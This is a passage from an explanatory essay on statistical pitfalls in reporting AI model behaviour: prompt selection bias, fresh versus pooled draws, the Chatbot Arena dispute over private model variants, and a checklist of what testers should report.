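None of these methods corrects for choosing a prompt because of its results. Suppose a tester draws ten responses to each of 200 prompts, and the true rate of the behaviour is 5% for every prompt. There is a 90% chance that at least one prompt will show the behaviour three or more times. A tester who picks that prompt would report a rate of at least 30%. Running a separate betting test on each prompt doesn't solve the problem, because each test can still have a 5% chance of a false alarm under Ville's inequality, or up to ten false alarms on average among the 200.

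One remedy is to raise the threshold from 20 to 4,000, which limits the chance of any false alarm across all 200 prompts to 5%. The higher threshold doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the rate, though. For that, the tester should fix the exact prompt and settings, draw new responses, and report only those. If they also run a betting test on the new responses, the capital has to start again at 1.

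Pooling the new draws with the old ones leaves some of the bias in place. If the chosen prompt showed the behaviour in three of its first ten draws and its true rate is 5%, 90 new draws would contain 4.5 more cases on average. The pooled estimate would then average 7.5%, which is 1.5 times the true rate, while an estimate from the new draws alone would average 5%.

A tester can also use fresh draws to measure a branch, but the rate applies only to the conversation history that led to it. To estimate a rate for whole conversations, the tester would have to start new ones from the beginning. Even if the rate is accurate, the prompt or branch is still unusual, so readers need to know how many others the tester tried.

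### Do new votes correct the choice of a model variant?

Chatbot Arena's operators and critics have argued over a large-scale version of this problem. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers privately tested many variants of a model on the site and published only the best one's score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. Even if the variants are equally good, luck will usually inflate the highest score, as it did for the most realistic branches in the Petri audits.

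To demonstrate this, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, since the gap was 17 points and the margins were about 20 points either way, but a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from that noise.

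The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in a simulation, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from ten variants. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck. Arena reports a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes in its own simulation, which used identical models.

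A rough calculation supports the lower figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 independent scores from identical models is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the excess would be about 25 points. Developers may also withdraw a private variant before it reaches the minimum, so they can drop one that starts badly.

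Arena also argues that this bias "quickly goes to zero" because the site keeps collecting votes. How quickly depends on what happens to the old ones. If they stay in the score, an initial bias of 11 points from 3,000 votes falls to roughly

$$11 \times \frac{3000}{3000+m}$$

after $m$ new votes. That leaves 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and 1.1 points after 27,000. If the site drops the old votes, the bias disappears immediately. Arena promised in its reply to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A later version of its policy, from Arena (2026), marks any score based on votes from before release as preliminary until there are enough new ones. This is a reasonable warning, but on these numbers 2,000 new votes would remove less than half of the bias unless the old votes also went.

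New votes can correct the score only if they go to the same model. In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the site's statement that the Llama 4 variant it had ranked was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site said it would add the publicly downloadable version separately. More votes for the customised variant would not have made its score an estimate of the public version's score.

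New votes also don't remove real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model that had done well on different internal tests, and the versions scored 1097 and 1059. If most of that gap is real, the better version will keep its lead. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is fair for the released model and the site's voters, but it doesn't show that the developer's models are typically that good or that the winner would lead on other tasks. A developer who submits one model is also competing against the best of another developer's 27 variants. Singh and colleagues therefore want the site to publish every variant's score and limit how many a developer can test at once.

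The argument about new votes applies even less to posted transcripts. A leaderboard keeps collecting votes on the winner, but people rarely keep sampling a prompt after posting its most startling response, so someone has to collect new responses deliberately.

### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about a model's behaviour much better if the tester reports the following, illustrated here with invented figures:

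- Prompts tried: 200, all written before sampling began, with the reported prompt chosen because it had the highest rate in the search.
- Draws per prompt: 10 each during the search and 120 fresh draws for the chosen prompt, all from the same model version with the same settings.
- Stopping rule: the search ended after 10 draws per prompt and the follow-up after 120, both fixed in advance. A tester who stopped early should describe the rule and any bets, or admit that there was no rule.
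- Branches discarded: 35, with the point at which each one split off and the reason for abandoning it.
- Rate on fresh draws: 14 of 120, or 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 19%.
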